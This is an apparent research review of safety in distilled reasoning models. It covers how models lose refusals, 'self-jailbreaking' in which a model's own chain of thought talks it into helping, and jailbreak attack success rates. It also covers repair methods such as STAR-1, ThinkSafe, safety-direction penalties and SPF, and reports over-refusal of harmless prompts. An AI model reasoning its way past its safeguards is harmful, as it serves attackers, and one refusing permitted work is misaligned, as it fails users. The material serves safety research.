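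MoreThink also made every student safer than normal reasoning did, although the gains on WildJailbreak were mostly small. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning gives a student the chance to reconsider. The results show that more reasoning does not always make a model less safe.

### Models that reasoning may protect

Jiang and colleagues tested two other models that write out their reasoning, QwQ-32B-Preview and Sky-T1-32B-Flash, both trained from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. On StrongREJECT, 97.1% of QwQ's responses were safe, compared with 51.4% of Sky-T1's. This gap shows how much safety depends on training, and QwQ's result shows that learning to reason at length doesn't have to make a chat model unsafe on plain requests.

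Ri and colleagues generated 32 replies to each request with reasoning on and 32 with it off, then compared the most common outcomes. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning complied more often, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more often. GPT-OSS-20B may differ because OpenAI had trained it to recall and apply safety rules in its chain of thought.

When it reasoned, GPT-OSS-20B refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, while the other three models answered more of both. Reasoning changed how cautious the models were without making them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. This is a reason to be careful with the ZeroThink results, because a student that refuses more harmful requests without reasoning may refuse more harmless ones too.

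The effect of reasoning on safety may also depend on model size. *SafeRBench* (2025) compared Qwen3 models with their reasoning on and off. Reasoning made the 0.6B model riskier, but it made the mid-sized models safer, with more refusals and less usable harmful content. It also made the largest model, with 235 billion parameters, riskier. If the mid-sized group includes Qwen3-8B, this conflicts with the results from Ri and colleagues and from Li and colleagues, who both found that model less safe with reasoning. Different requests and scoring could explain the conflict, so these results don't establish a size at which reasoning starts making models safer.

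### Is self-jailbreaking different from forgetting?

Yong and Bach argue that self-jailbreaking is distinct from catastrophic forgetting. In their account, forgetting means that changes to a model's weights directly suppress its refusals. A self-jailbreaking model retains the knowledge that it should refuse, but its reasoning produces a justification for helping. As support, they cite the gains from ZeroThink, which skips the reasoning where that justification would appear.

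The distilled models retain some ability to refuse. Their chains of thought often identify the harm, and steering or removing the reasoning can restore refusals. But recognising harm isn't unique to self-jailbreaking. Guo and colleagues found signs that chat models trained on 100 ordinary instructions still recognised harmful requests, even though they complied without writing any chain of thought.

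Removing the reasoning also restores more refusals in some students than in others. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, OpenThinker-32B regained about 87% of the refusals it had lost, OpenThinker-7B about 73%, and s1.1-32B only about 34%. Most of the loss in s1.1-32B must therefore have another cause, although that model belongs to the family of students that Yong and Bach studied most closely.

Yong and Bach's own measurements suggest that training had made s1.1-7B more compliant before it began to reason. At the last token of the prompt, its hidden state already leaned strongly towards compliance, while that of the model it was trained from leaned away. This shift comes from the changed weights, which is close to what Yong and Bach mean by forgetting. The excuses in the model's reasoning may then make it more compliant still.

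Yong and Bach acknowledge that self-jailbreaking explains only some of the failures. The lowest ASR in their range was 60%, and self-jailbreaking explained at most 60% of failures. Even if every answer with an excuse became a refusal, the ASR would still be at least 24%, about five times the upper limit for the comparison models.

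## How many safety examples does it take to restore refusal?

Fifty safety examples were enough to keep one student model refusing plain harmful requests while it learned to reason. After distillation, a thousand were enough to make five of DeepSeek's student models answer nearly all such requests safely. Disguised requests are harder to handle safely, and for them the content of the examples has mattered more than their number.

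### Two ways to add safety examples

A developer can mix safety examples into the reasoning data, or distil the student first and then add a short stage of safety training. Mixed-in safety examples keep pushing the student towards refusal throughout training, which helps prevent the damage that a separate stage would have to repair. The safety examples in a separate stage also don't protect the student's mathematical ability, so developers often add some harmless or reasoning examples to that stage.

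A safety example has the same form as any other trace, with a prompt, a chain of thought and an answer. In one example used to illustrate STAR-1, a collection of 1,000 safety examples, the prompt asks how to write a deceptive email to steal banking details. The chain of thought identifies the privacy policy the request would break and the rule that calls for a refusal. The answer declines in one sentence.

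Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-1*, removed duplicates from about 530,000 harmful requests, leaving 40,961. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories of harm, and the researchers wrote a policy for each category. DeepSeek-R1 received each request with its policy and wrote the chain of thought and answer. The researchers then left the policy out of the prompt in the training examples, so the student model has to learn to recall it.

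GPT-4o then scored the examples on safety, use of the right policy and soundness of reasoning. Only 2,368 got full marks on all three. The researchers removed examples from the most common sources and categories until 1,000 remained.

### Fifty examples in the mix

Yong and Bach trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 1,000 reasoning examples in s1.1 plus 50 examples from STAR-1, and called the result SAFE-S1.1-7B. They made a Llama version the same way. The table compares each student's attack success rate (ASR) with that of a student trained on s1.1 alone.

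| Student | StrongREJECT, plain requests | Adaptive attack | Request put in the past tense | Reply started for the model | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, s1.1 only | 80.2% | 85.4% | 88.6% | 92.1% | 90.7% |
| Qwen 7B, with 50 safety examples | 4.9% | 14.3% | 16.8% | 14.6% | 19.7% |
| Llama 8B, s1.1 only | 81.7% | 87.2% | 89.4% | 93.8% | 94.1% |
| Llama 8B, with 50 safety examples | 8.1% | 16.7% | 17.2% | 14.4% | 24.6% |

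Yong and Bach report that SAFE-S1.1-7B refuses over 95% of harmful requests, which matches its attack success rate of 4.9% on StrongREJECT. They found no loss of accuracy on GPQA or on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. They did not test for over-refusal, so some of the gain could come from the model becoming too cautious.

The student SAFE-S1.1-7B still made excuses in about 37% of its safe replies, so the 50 examples made the model less likely to act on its self-jailbreaking but did not eliminate it.

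Both versions started from chat models that already refused, and the safety examples were present throughout training. The experiment therefore shows that 50 examples can preserve refusal, but not that 50 would restore it in a student that had already lost it.

More safety examples of the same kind helped only a little. Yong and Bach compared their Llama student with a model trained on all of STAR-1, which has twenty times as many safety examples. The larger set lowered the attack success rate from 8.1% to 7.8% on StrongREJECT and from 24.6% to 21.4% on WildJailbreak. Yong and Bach suggest that the examples need to include disguised requests, since STAR-1 relies on plain ones.

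### A thousand examples after distillation

Wang and colleagues applied their safety training to five of DeepSeek's already distilled models. They trained all the weights for five passes over the data with a batch size of 128, or only about 40 updates. For an 8B model, this took 45 minutes on eight GPUs.

The table gives average scores on four safety benchmarks and five reasoning benchmarks. Llama-Guard judged whether replies were safe.

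| Student | Safe replies, before → after | Safe replies, chat sibling | Reasoning, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 35.8% → 90.3% | 81.6% | 44.2% → 43.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 45.4% → 93.3% | 80.7% | 60.4% → 57.4% |
| Llama 8B | 55.7% → 94.6% | 85.0% | 56.3% → 55.2% |
| Qwen 14B | 64.5% → 95.6% | 86.5% | 70.2% → 68.8% |
| Qwen 32B | 68.4% → 96.1% | 88.0% | 74.8% → 76.1% |

Safety rose by 40 points on average, and reasoning accuracy fell by 1.1 points. Every student was then safer than its chat counterpart on these tests. The safety gains were largest in the smallest students, which had the most room to improve.

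The reasoning losses are hard to measure precisely. The 7B student's 3-point drop came from two fewer correct answers on AIME, nine fewer on GPQA and nine fewer on a programming test. Its scores on the other two benchmarks rose slightly.

An outside test found more serious drawbacks. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues, 2025) compared the released STAR-1 models with RealSafe-R1, another set of DeepSeek's distilled models, which had been safety-trained on 15,000 examples. The researchers sent each model 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, first unchanged and then disguised by PAIR, an automated attack that rewrites a request based on the model's replies. They measured over-refusal on 150 harmless XSTest prompts, and reasoning by the average score on two mathematics tests and a programming test.

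| Student and safety data | ASR, plain | ASR, PAIR | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, none | 60.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% | 58.4% |
| Qwen 7B, STAR-1 | 0.0% | 42.0% | 34.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen 7B, RealSafe-R1 | 0.0% | 8.0% | 36.0% | 58.3% |
| Qwen 32B, none | 36.0% | 64.0% | 2.0% | 73.5% |
| Qwen 32B, STAR-1 | 0.0% | 46.0% | 12.4% | 70.6% |
| Qwen 32B, RealSafe-R1 | 0.0% | 12.0% | 16.0% | 72.3% |

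STAR-1 stopped every plain attack but far fewer disguised ones, while RealSafe-R1 resisted both. The two 7B models also refused about a third of harmless prompts, which is a serious drawback for users. Each attack success rate comes from only 50 requests, so one reply changes it by 2 points, but the gap between STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 on PAIR is much larger.

### Larger collections with weaker results

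Jiang and colleagues' SafeChain dataset has about 40,000 examples but improved safety less than STAR-1's 1,000. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained several models on SafeChain. The harmful-reply rate on StrongREJECT fell from 63.58% to 54.63% for DeepSeek's 7B student and from 53.99% to 46.33% for its 8B student. Average reasoning accuracy barely changed for the 7B student but fell by 3.6 points for the 8B.

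The same dataset made Qwen3 models less safe on these requests. Qwen3-8B's harmful-reply rate rose from 4.47% to 38.95%, and the three smaller Qwen3 models also got worse.

The way Jiang and colleagues selected their examples may help explain this. They sampled five replies to each prompt and kept the prompt only if a classifier judged all five safe. If a teacher answers a prompt safely with probability α, and the replies are independent, the chance of keeping the prompt is:

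P(keep) = α⁵

A prompt that the teacher answers safely 90% of the time has a 59% chance of staying in the dataset, compared with 3% for a prompt it answers safely half the time. The filter therefore removes many of the prompts that the teacher handles less well. Harmless replies can also pass the filter without being refusals, so the student may get more training examples of answering than of refusing.

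Zhang and colleagues at China Unicom fine-tuned R1 and all six of DeepSeek's original students on about 50,000 examples. The data combined safety instructions, on subjects such as discrimination and infringement of rights, with reasoning examples meant to protect the models' other abilities. They don't report how many of each kind they used, so 50,000 is an upper limit on the number of safety examples.

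On the Chinese-language benchmark, the six students' average rejection rate rose from 59.36% to 66.92%. The responsibility rate, which counts replies offering responsible guidance, rose from 50.65% to 65.88%, and the harm rate halved from 3.13% to 1.55%. All three averages were better than those of the comparison chat models. The paper's introduction gives an 18.39-point gain in the rejection rate across all seven models, but its results table shows a rise from 60.54% to 68.93%, or 8.39 points.

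Across the models, reasoning scores changed by −3.1 to +1.1 points on MATH-500 and by −1.8 to +5.0 points on GPQA, while programming scores fell by 0.3 to 4.1 points. The safety gains were largest on discrimination, which the training data targeted, so they may not carry over equally to requests about weapons or cybercrime.

### Why R1's own safe answers worked poorly

These differences suggest that developers can't judge a safety dataset by its size. Zhang, Loye and colleagues tested the effect of content directly by giving four models (DeepSeek's 7B, 8B and 32B students and Qwen3-14B) about the same number of examples written in different ways.

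The researchers combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates and collected replies. They used a classifier called ReasoningShield to keep only the replies with both safe reasoning and a safe answer. Each training set had 1,000 of these examples and 100 harmless XSTest prompts. In the simplest version, DeepSeek-R1 answered the harmful questions with no special instructions.

Training on these replies lowered the average ASR on plain requests from 36.5% to 10.5%, but the ASR under PAIR only fell from 76.0% to 63.0%. R1's answers were all safe according to the classifier, yet they gave little protection against disguised requests. The researchers found five risky patterns in R1's reasoning:

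- **Lack of safety awareness:** the reasoning treats a harmful request as an ordinary task.
- **Strong vacillation:** it recognises the harm but debates whether to help anyway.
- **Weak vacillation:** it decides against the harmful part but considers going along with the disguise, for instance by refusing in the voice of a character the user has asked for.
- **Harmful additions:** it reveals useful details while discussing the danger.
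- **Inconsistency:** the reasoning and the answer reach different conclusions.

ReasoningShield removed many examples of the other patterns, but the share of replies with weak vacillation rose from 33% to 66%. These replies contain nothing harmful, so a safety classifier is unlikely to reject them.

To see which patterns mattered, the researchers trained the 7B student on sets of 250 examples. Removing every pattern except weak vacillation did not improve safety. Removing weak vacillation as well cut the ASR from 45% to 21%. This is fairly strong evidence that training on weak vacillation makes the student less safe, although the cleaner set may also have contained different or easier requests. A student that learns to stay in character while leaving out the harmful content may stay in character but fail to leave out the harmful content when given a new jailbreak.

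Filtering out all five patterns would have left only 6.6% of R1's replies. The researchers instead told R1 to refuse immediately in both its reasoning and its answer, without looking for another way to fulfil the request. They called the resulting data "Improved CoT" (chain of thought). They also tried the instruction used for RealSafe-R1, which tells the teacher to look for legal and ethical risks but doesn't forbid it from looking for another way to fulfil the request.

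### Short, templated and empty reasoning

If hesitation causes harm, short reasoning might work as well as long reasoning. The researchers had GPT-4o write one set of brief chains of thought and another set that checked each request against a fixed list of eight kinds of unsafe content. A final dataset used an empty chain of thought followed by a standard refusal.

The table gives averages across the four models, calculated from the individual results.

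| Safety data | Average length (tokens) | ASR, plain | ASR, PAIR | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.5% | 76.0% | 2.0% | 64.8% |
| R1, no special instructions | 566 | 10.5% | 63.0% | 1.9% | 64.0% |
| R1, RealSafe instruction | 435 | 1.5% | 26.0% | 5.5% | 65.1% |
| R1, Improved CoT | 397 | 1.0% | 13.0% | 7.5% | 62.7% |
| GPT-4o, short | 155 | 3.5% | 13.5% | 6.9% | 63.7% |
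| GPT-4o, template | 176 | 5.0% | 7.0% | 9.4% | 64.1% |
| Empty reasoning | 17 | 30.0% | 38.5% | 4.8% | 56.0% |

Training on short or templated reasoning protected the models about as well as training on the improved R1 data, so safety training doesn't seem to need the long deliberation that helps with mathematics. But GPT-4o wrote both of the shorter sets, so the teacher differed as well as the length. The 7B student's average ASR across plain and disguised requests was 14.7% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the short examples and 7.3% when GPT-4o wrote them.

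Empty reasoning did worst on average, but its effect varied widely between models. It left the 7B student's average ASR unchanged and cut Qwen3-14B's from 60.0% to 1.3%. The poor average result is compatible with the ZeroThink results because ZeroThink imposes the empty chain on every request, while a student trained on empty chains has to generate one itself. If the student fails to recognise a request as harmful, it may start reasoning as usual and comply.

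Including the 100 harmless examples reduced the 7B student's over-refusal but raised its average ASR. Over-refusal reached as much as 54.7% without them and no more than 12% with them, while ASR rose from 1.3%–2.0% to 4.0%–7.3%. The examples came from the same benchmark as the 150 over-refusal test prompts, though the prompts were different. This may give the researchers' own models an advantage over STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 on over-refusal.

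In the same study, 1,000 safety examples worked much better than 100. This is compatible with the result with 50 examples, because the two studies differed in both the models and the requests they used. Yong and Bach were preserving refusal in a chat model, and their lowest figures were for plain requests. Zhang, Loye and colleagues were repairing a student that DeepSeek had built from a model that had only been pretrained, and their average included two kinds of disguised request.

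### Safety examples written by the student

Even good examples from a teacher may be hard for a student to learn from if the teacher writes in an unfamiliar way. Lee and colleagues therefore had each student write its own. Their method, ThinkSafe, works as follows:

1. The researchers put an instruction before each harmful prompt, saying that the prompt is harmful and that the model should refuse.
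2. The student writes a chain of thought and an answer. It also answers harmless prompts, without the added instruction.
3. Llama-Guard removes any reply it judges unsafe.
4. The student trains on the remaining replies, paired with the original prompts, so it learns to refuse without the instruction.

The reason for using the student's own text can be stated mathematically. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero when they match. For any set of training replies that all pass the safety filter:

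KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

Here r is the distribution of training replies, p is the student's distribution before safety training, α is the chance that one of the student's replies passes the filter, and p⁺ is p with the failing replies removed. The first term does not depend on who writes the examples. If 80% of the student's replies pass, it is −log 0.8, or about 0.22. The second term is zero only when the examples follow the student's distribution of safe replies.

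Examples from a teacher usually make the second term positive, meaning that training on them changes the student more than safety requires. ThinkSafe's added instruction also shifts the distribution for harmful prompts, so the match isn't exact for those prompts. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller divergence doesn't guarantee better performance.

Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and DeepSeek students with 1.5 to 8 billion were trained using the prompts from SafeChain's dataset. The table shows results for three models. DirectRefusal pairs refusals with a fixed piece of reasoning. The reasoning score is the average score on four benchmarks.

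| Model and safety data | Harmful, StrongREJECT | Harmful, WildJailbreak | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, none | 63.58% | 53.15% | 1.20% | 69.18% |
| DeepSeek 7B, DirectRefusal | 33.55% | 50.20% | 43.60% | 67.64% |
| DeepSeek 7B, STAR-1 | 47.92% | 48.75% | 2.40% | 68.19% |
| DeepSeek 7B, ThinkSafe | 41.85% | 35.40% | 0.40% | 69.61% |
| DeepSeek 8B, none | 53.99% | 49.70% | 0.40% | 67.68% |
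| DeepSeek 8B, DirectRefusal | 0.64% | 32.60% | 50.00% | 62.94% |
| DeepSeek 8B, STAR-1 | 3.51% | 17.60% | 12.00% | 64.51% |
| DeepSeek 8B, ThinkSafe | 26.52% | 21.15% | 1.60% | 67.57% |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 4.47% | 38.35% | 0.40% | 76.08% |
| Qwen3-8B, DirectRefusal | 1.92% | 28.05% | 37.60% | 77.98% |
| Qwen3-8B, STAR-1 | 1.28% | 29.25% | 6.80% | 78.59% |
| Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe | 0.32% | 7.35% | 1.20% | 78.42% |

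ThinkSafe kept over-refusal low and preserved reasoning in all three models. It worked best on Qwen3-8B, which already refused nearly all plain requests. DeepSeek's 7B and 8B students still gave many harmful replies. This fits a limitation that Lee and colleagues point out. The method depends on the student having some safety knowledge, which a model without earlier safety training may lack.

The comparison between ThinkSafe and STAR-1 is probably unfair to STAR-1. Wang and colleagues reported 99% safe replies on StrongREJECT for the 7B student, while Lee and colleagues found 47.92% harmful replies after training the same student on the same data. Wang and colleagues updated all the weights, whereas Lee and colleagues used LoRA for every method. A thousand examples may be too few to change a student much through LoRA. SafeChain is a better comparison because it shares ThinkSafe's prompts.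 ThinkSafe was safer than SafeChain on both sets of harmful requests for all three models.

Two further experiments support the choice of method. Qwen3-8B became no safer when trained on self-written examples made without the added instruction and with SafeChain's five-reply filter. Lee and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek's 1.5B student on each other's examples, and Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy. Some of that loss could reflect poorer traces from the DeepSeek student, but it shows that examples from another model can greatly reduce reasoning accuracy even when the two models are similar in size.

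### Is there a safety tax?

Huang and colleagues (2025) coined the term "safety tax" for the reasoning ability that a model loses when safety training restores its refusals. Lee and colleagues tested DirectRefusal, which comes from that study. Training with it lowered reasoning accuracy by 4.7 points in DeepSeek's 8B student and by 4.3 points in Qwen3-0.6B, which also refused 83.6% of harmless XSTest prompts. But Qwen3-8B's reasoning improved slightly after the same training, so the loss doesn't occur in every model.

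Much of the loss in reasoning ability seems to come from teaching the student to skip its reasoning. When Zhang, Loye and colleagues trained a 32B student on safety examples with empty chains of thought, its MATH-500 score fell from 92.2% to 52.2%. With short reasoning in those examples, it scored 91.8%. Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning from ThinkSafe's refusals but left it in the harmless examples. The 8B student's reasoning score fell from 67.57% to 64.1%, and it also became less safe. Lee and colleagues suspect that switching between thinking and not thinking disrupts the student's learned behavior, but they haven't tested this.

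Safety examples that include reasoning can still reduce a student's reasoning ability. STAR-1's examples contain full chains of thought, and the 8B student still lost about 3 points in Lee and colleagues' tests, compared with 1.1 in Wang and colleagues' own. The benchmarks and training methods differed, but neither result suggests that a student must lose much of its reasoning ability to refuse reliably.

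### What the small numbers imply

Forty updates seem too few to teach a model what is harmful about fraud, weapons and harassment. A simpler explanation is that the student model already contained this information and safety training made it use it when responding. The quick recovery that Guo and colleagues saw after ordinary fine-tuning also fits this explanation.

A model can learn during pretraining that ransomware is harmful without learning to refuse requests for it. It can then need only a few examples to learn refusal as a new rule. The STAR-1 results make this a serious possibility, because all five students came from pretrained-only models rather than chat models. The 1.5B student went from 18.2% to 93.3% safe replies on StrongREJECT.

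The results from these students are inconclusive because the students may have learned some refusals before the safety stage, as their ZeroThink results suggest. A cleaner test would distil a chat model and its pretrained-only version on the same traces, after checking that the traces contain no refusals. Researchers would then train both students on 10, 50, 100 and 500 safety examples. If the former chat model needed 10 examples to reach a given ASR and the other needed 500, some of the chat model's earlier refusal training probably survived distillation. If both needed 50, quick recovery would be weak evidence about what distillation had done.

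Researchers could also train the former chat model to refuse a harmless subject, such as gardening, with the same number of examples. If it learned this new refusal just as quickly, speed alone couldn't show that an old one had returned.

Another test would train a student on safety examples about one kind of harm, such as fraud, and measure how often it refuses requests about weapons or harassment. If the ability to refuse was only suppressed, it should return for all the subjects the chat model used to refuse. But a student might also generalise from fraud to other harms, so the student built from the pretrained-only model would need the same test for comparison.

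The pattern of refusals could provide more specific evidence, because chat models differ in which borderline requests they decline. If a repaired student again declined the same borderline requests as its starting model, including ones unlike any of the safety examples, it would be unlikely to have newly learned those refusals from the examples.

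## Can refusal be kept without adding safety examples?

Developers can also protect refusal by limiting what reasoning training changes in the student. Zhu and colleagues did this with two small models and brought the rate of harmful answers back to about its original level. But one model then often got stuck in repetitive loops, and the other mostly stopped writing a chain of thought. Simpler limits worked well when the student trained on 100 harmless examples but less well with 5,000. Another method, published in 2026, kept chat models safe during training on mathematics and code, but the training data contained only short answers.

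### A penalty on moving away from refusal

The method that Zhu and colleagues developed, the Safety-Direction Penalty, discourages training from moving the student's hidden states along the safety direction, which separates refusing from complying. It works as follows:

1. Extract the safety direction at each layer of the starting model from 520 pairs of refusals and compliant answers.
2. Train a student on the reasoning traces without protection. Find the layers where training changed the hidden states much more for harmful requests than for everyday instructions. These were layers 20 to 26 in the 3B model and 15 to 19 in the 7B.
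3. Train a new student from the same starting model, with a penalty on displacement (movement along the safety direction) in those layers.
4. Test the new student. If it is still unsafe, check whether displacement persists in layers without a penalty.
5. If it does, extend the penalty to neighbouring layers that also changed more for harmful requests, and train again.

The full training loss is:

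L = L_CE + γ × (1/|M|) × Σ d_ℓ²

L_CE is the ordinary SFT loss on the reasoning traces. M is the set of penalised layers, |M| is the number of those layers, and Σ sums the squared displacements d_ℓ² over them. d_ℓ is the displacement at layer ℓ between the starting model and the student, measured at the last token of the same text. γ sets the strength of the penalty and was 0.5 in the main experiments.

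Suppose, using invented numbers, that M has two layers with displacements of −3 and 1. The penalty is 0.5 × (9 + 1)/2 = 2.5. If training changes the −3 to −1, the penalty falls to 0.5 × (1 + 1)/2 = 0.5. This change lowers the total loss if it raises the SFT loss by less than 2.

Because the displacement is squared, the penalty is the same for moving towards refusal as for moving the same distance away from it. The penalty therefore keeps the student close to its starting model but doesn't make it safer. It doesn't directly limit changes at right angles to the safety direction, so the student has room to learn mathematics.

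Zhu and colleagues calculated the penalty only on reasoning traces. They trained the students with LoRA, so they could run each trace with the added weights switched on and off and compare the hidden states. The protection carried over to harmful requests in the 7B model, where average displacement on those requests in the penalised layers went from −7.08 to 0.05. They argue that it carries over because the added weights are the same for every input, but this doesn't strictly follow, since the same weights can have different effects on different inputs.

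### Safety and reasoning with the penalty

Penalising layers 15 to 19 was enough for the 7B model. In the 3B model, penalising layers 20 to 26 barely reduced harmful answers. Displacement in the later layers averaged −3.0, about the same as without a penalty, so Zhu and colleagues extended the penalty to layers 19 to 32. The table shows the final results.

| Model | Harmful answers, HEx-PHI | SafetyBench | GPQA | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
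|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, starting model | 10.0% | 69.1% | 29.7% | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| 3B, no penalty | 20.3% | 57.9% | 28.6% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| 3B, with penalty | 10.0% | 69.6% | 25.9% | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| 7B, starting model | 13.3% | 79.5% | 33.3% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| 7B, no penalty | 25.3% | 76.5% | 35.7% | 10.8% | 7.5% |
| 7B, with penalty | 11.3% | 79.4% | 31.3% | 15.0% | 9.6% |

Both safety measures returned to about their original levels. GPQA scores were 2.7 and 4.5 points lower than without the penalty, but with 448 questions these differences could be due to chance. The results are weak evidence of whether the penalty would preserve a large gain in reasoning, because the students trained without it had hardly improved.

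The protected 3B model's harmful-answer rate recovered, but it mostly did not refuse in the normal way. It wrote a chain of thought for every harmful request, and the judge counted 270 of its 300 replies as refusals. Only 89 of these were ordinary refusals. The other 181 were repetitive loops of reasoning that eventually ended in a refusal or were cut off, and 56 of the loops contained some harmful content.

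The penalty made the 7B model safer mainly by reducing how often it wrote a chain of thought, from 60% of the harmful requests to 18%. When the model did write one, its answer was harmful 42% of the time, compared with 39% without the penalty. The penalty might therefore give little protection in a product that makes the model reason before every answer.

### How sensitive is the penalty to its settings?

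To choose the layers, Zhu and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar two sets of hidden states are. It is 1 when they have the same structure and lower when they differ. They compared the starting model with the unprotected student and calculated a ratio for each layer:

r = (1 − CKA_harmful) / (1 − CKA_everyday)

A ratio above 1 means training changed the layer more for harmful requests than for everyday instructions. At layer 23 of the 3B model, CKA was 0.819 for harmful requests and 0.920 for everyday ones, so the ratio was about 2.3.

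Widening the set still took some judgement. The stated rule was to include all neighbouring layers with a ratio above 1, but the researchers left out layers 33 to 35, whose ratios were only 1.02 to 1.05. They also left out layer 18, with a ratio of 1.31, because the model had only begun to represent the decision to refuse at that layer.

Penalising more layers did not always help. When Zhu and colleagues extended the 7B penalty to layers 15 to 23, harmful answers rose from 11.33% to 19.33%. They suggest that the wider penalty pushed displacement into layer 24, where it changed from −2.66 to −5.90. But the unprotected student had a displacement of −19.30 in that layer, and the wider penalty more than halved displacement in the last three layers. Displacement alone therefore doesn't explain why the student became less safe.

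The strength of the penalty also had an uneven effect on the 3B model:

| Strength γ | Harmful answers | SafetyBench | GPQA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 64.9% | 27.5% | 6.7% |
| 0.05 | 10.3% | 67.4% | 26.8% | 6.7% |
| 0.1 | 18.0% | 67.7% | 23.4% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 10.0% | 69.6% | 25.9% | 3.8% |
| 1.0 | 9.3% | 66.5% | 23.7% | 3.3% |
| 5.0 | 13.3% | 66.6% | 27.7% | 4.2% |

The weakest penalty gave the fewest harmful answers. Unless much of this variation is noise, this is hard to reconcile with the idea that reducing displacement restores safety. The main results may also somewhat overstate safety, because Zhu and colleagues used HEx-PHI requests both to choose the layers and to measure final safety.

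They tested the penalty only on the two models that had become less safe while keeping their reasoning ability, so it is not known whether the penalty would harm a student that would have stayed safe anyway, such as their 14B model. They also did not compare it with other defences.

### LoRA and ASAM

In LoRA, the added weights for each original weight matrix W are the product of two much smaller matrices:

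W_new = W + cBA

If W has 3,584 rows and 3,584 columns, it contains about 12.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain only about 115,000 weights. The constant c scales the change. The rank limits the form of the change but not its size, so the added weights can keep growing in magnitude as training continues.

Adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM) can train all the weights but looks for a solution where small changes to them do little damage. In simplified form, it minimises:

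max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + ε)

Here θ is the model's weights, L is the training loss, ε is a small change to the weights, and ρ limits its size. Before each update, ASAM moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss most, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. It is called adaptive because it allows larger changes to larger weights. If the training data contains only harmless examples, ASAM steers the weights toward a region where the loss on the harmless task is flat, but the loss on refusal may not be flat there.

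Guo and colleagues tested both methods on the chat models they had trained on ordinary Alpaca instructions. Each table cell gives the attack success rate on HEx-PHI after 100 examples, then after 5,000.

| Model | Ordinary training | LoRA | ASAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 75.40% / 71.20% | 2.40% / 44.80% | 63.30% / 68.50% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 85.70% / 74.80% | 24.50% / 58.80% | 77.60% / 67.30% |
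| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 59.60% / 67.60% | 11.00% / 31.20% | 42.10% / 49.40% |
| Qwen, original | 63.60% / 57.88% | 4.50% / 9.09% | 32.70% / 60.30% |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 72.40% / 69.39% | 0.10% / 21.21% | 18.70% / 52.12% |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 67.50% / 57.58% | 2.50% / 16.67% | 24.50% / 34.24% |

LoRA protected every model better than ASAM did, but ASR under LoRA rose with more data in all six models. ASAM helped Qwen considerably at 100 examples and Llama much less. At 5,000 examples, the original Qwen model did slightly worse with ASAM than with ordinary training.

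Guo and colleagues argue that LoRA and ASAM at first limit how much the last layers change, where they say the damage occurs, but that small changes add up over a longer run. This is plausible for LoRA, since training on 100 examples took about 20 updates and training on 5,000 took nearly 800. However, they published sharpness measurements only for models trained in the ordinary way, so they haven't shown that LoRA or ASAM worked by reducing sharpness.

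Guo and colleagues also suggest catastrophic forgetting as an explanation at 5,000 examples, but this explains the LoRA results less well. Between 100 and 5,000 examples, the original Llama model's MMLU score fell by only 3 points, while its ASR rose by 42 points. Guo and colleagues didn't report how well each model had learned the new instructions, so some of LoRA's early protection may be because the model had learned less.

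LoRA alone is not enough to protect a student trained on long reasoning traces. Zhu and colleagues used it for all their students, and the unprotected 3B and 7B models still became less safe.

### Removing the conflicting part of each update

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, introduced safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), which compares each training update with a single safety example. The example pairs the question "How can I bypass safety checks?" with a short refusal. At each step, SPF calculates one gradient for the batch of training data and another for the safety example. If their dot product is zero or positive, training goes ahead as usual. If it is negative, the update would make the refusal less likely, so SPF removes the conflicting part:

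G_new = G − UUᵀG

G is the training gradient for one block of weights, arranged as a matrix. The columns of U are the main directions of the safety gradient, and Uᵀ is U with its rows and columns swapped. For example, if the training gradient were (3, −2) and the safety gradient (0, 1), their dot product would be −2, and SPF would remove the second component, leaving (3, 0).

Removing about ten directions per block was enough. These directions accounted for 85% to 90% of the safety gradient's strength, measured by its squared singular values. Removing 100 or more noticeably reduced math accuracy.

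Zhang, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models on GSM8K mathematics problems and, separately, on writing SQL database queries. The table gives the ASR on HEx-PHI before fine-tuning, after ordinary fine-tuning and after SPF.

| Model | Mathematics | SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% → 7.6% → 0.0% | 1.5% → 28.5% → 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% → 29.4% → 1.8% | 23.6% → 34.5% → 4.2% |
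| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% → 14.5% → 0.3% | 12.1% → 21.8% → 1.5% |

The paper also gives 27.0% for Qwen after ordinary SQL training, but both figures are far above the SPF result. SPF had almost no effect on what the models learned. Llama solved 84.7% of the mathematics problems with SPF and 84.9% without it, and the other two models scored the same either way. Unlike LoRA and ASAM, SPF kept working as training went on, and the ASR stayed close to zero on mathematics and SQL over 20 passes through the data.

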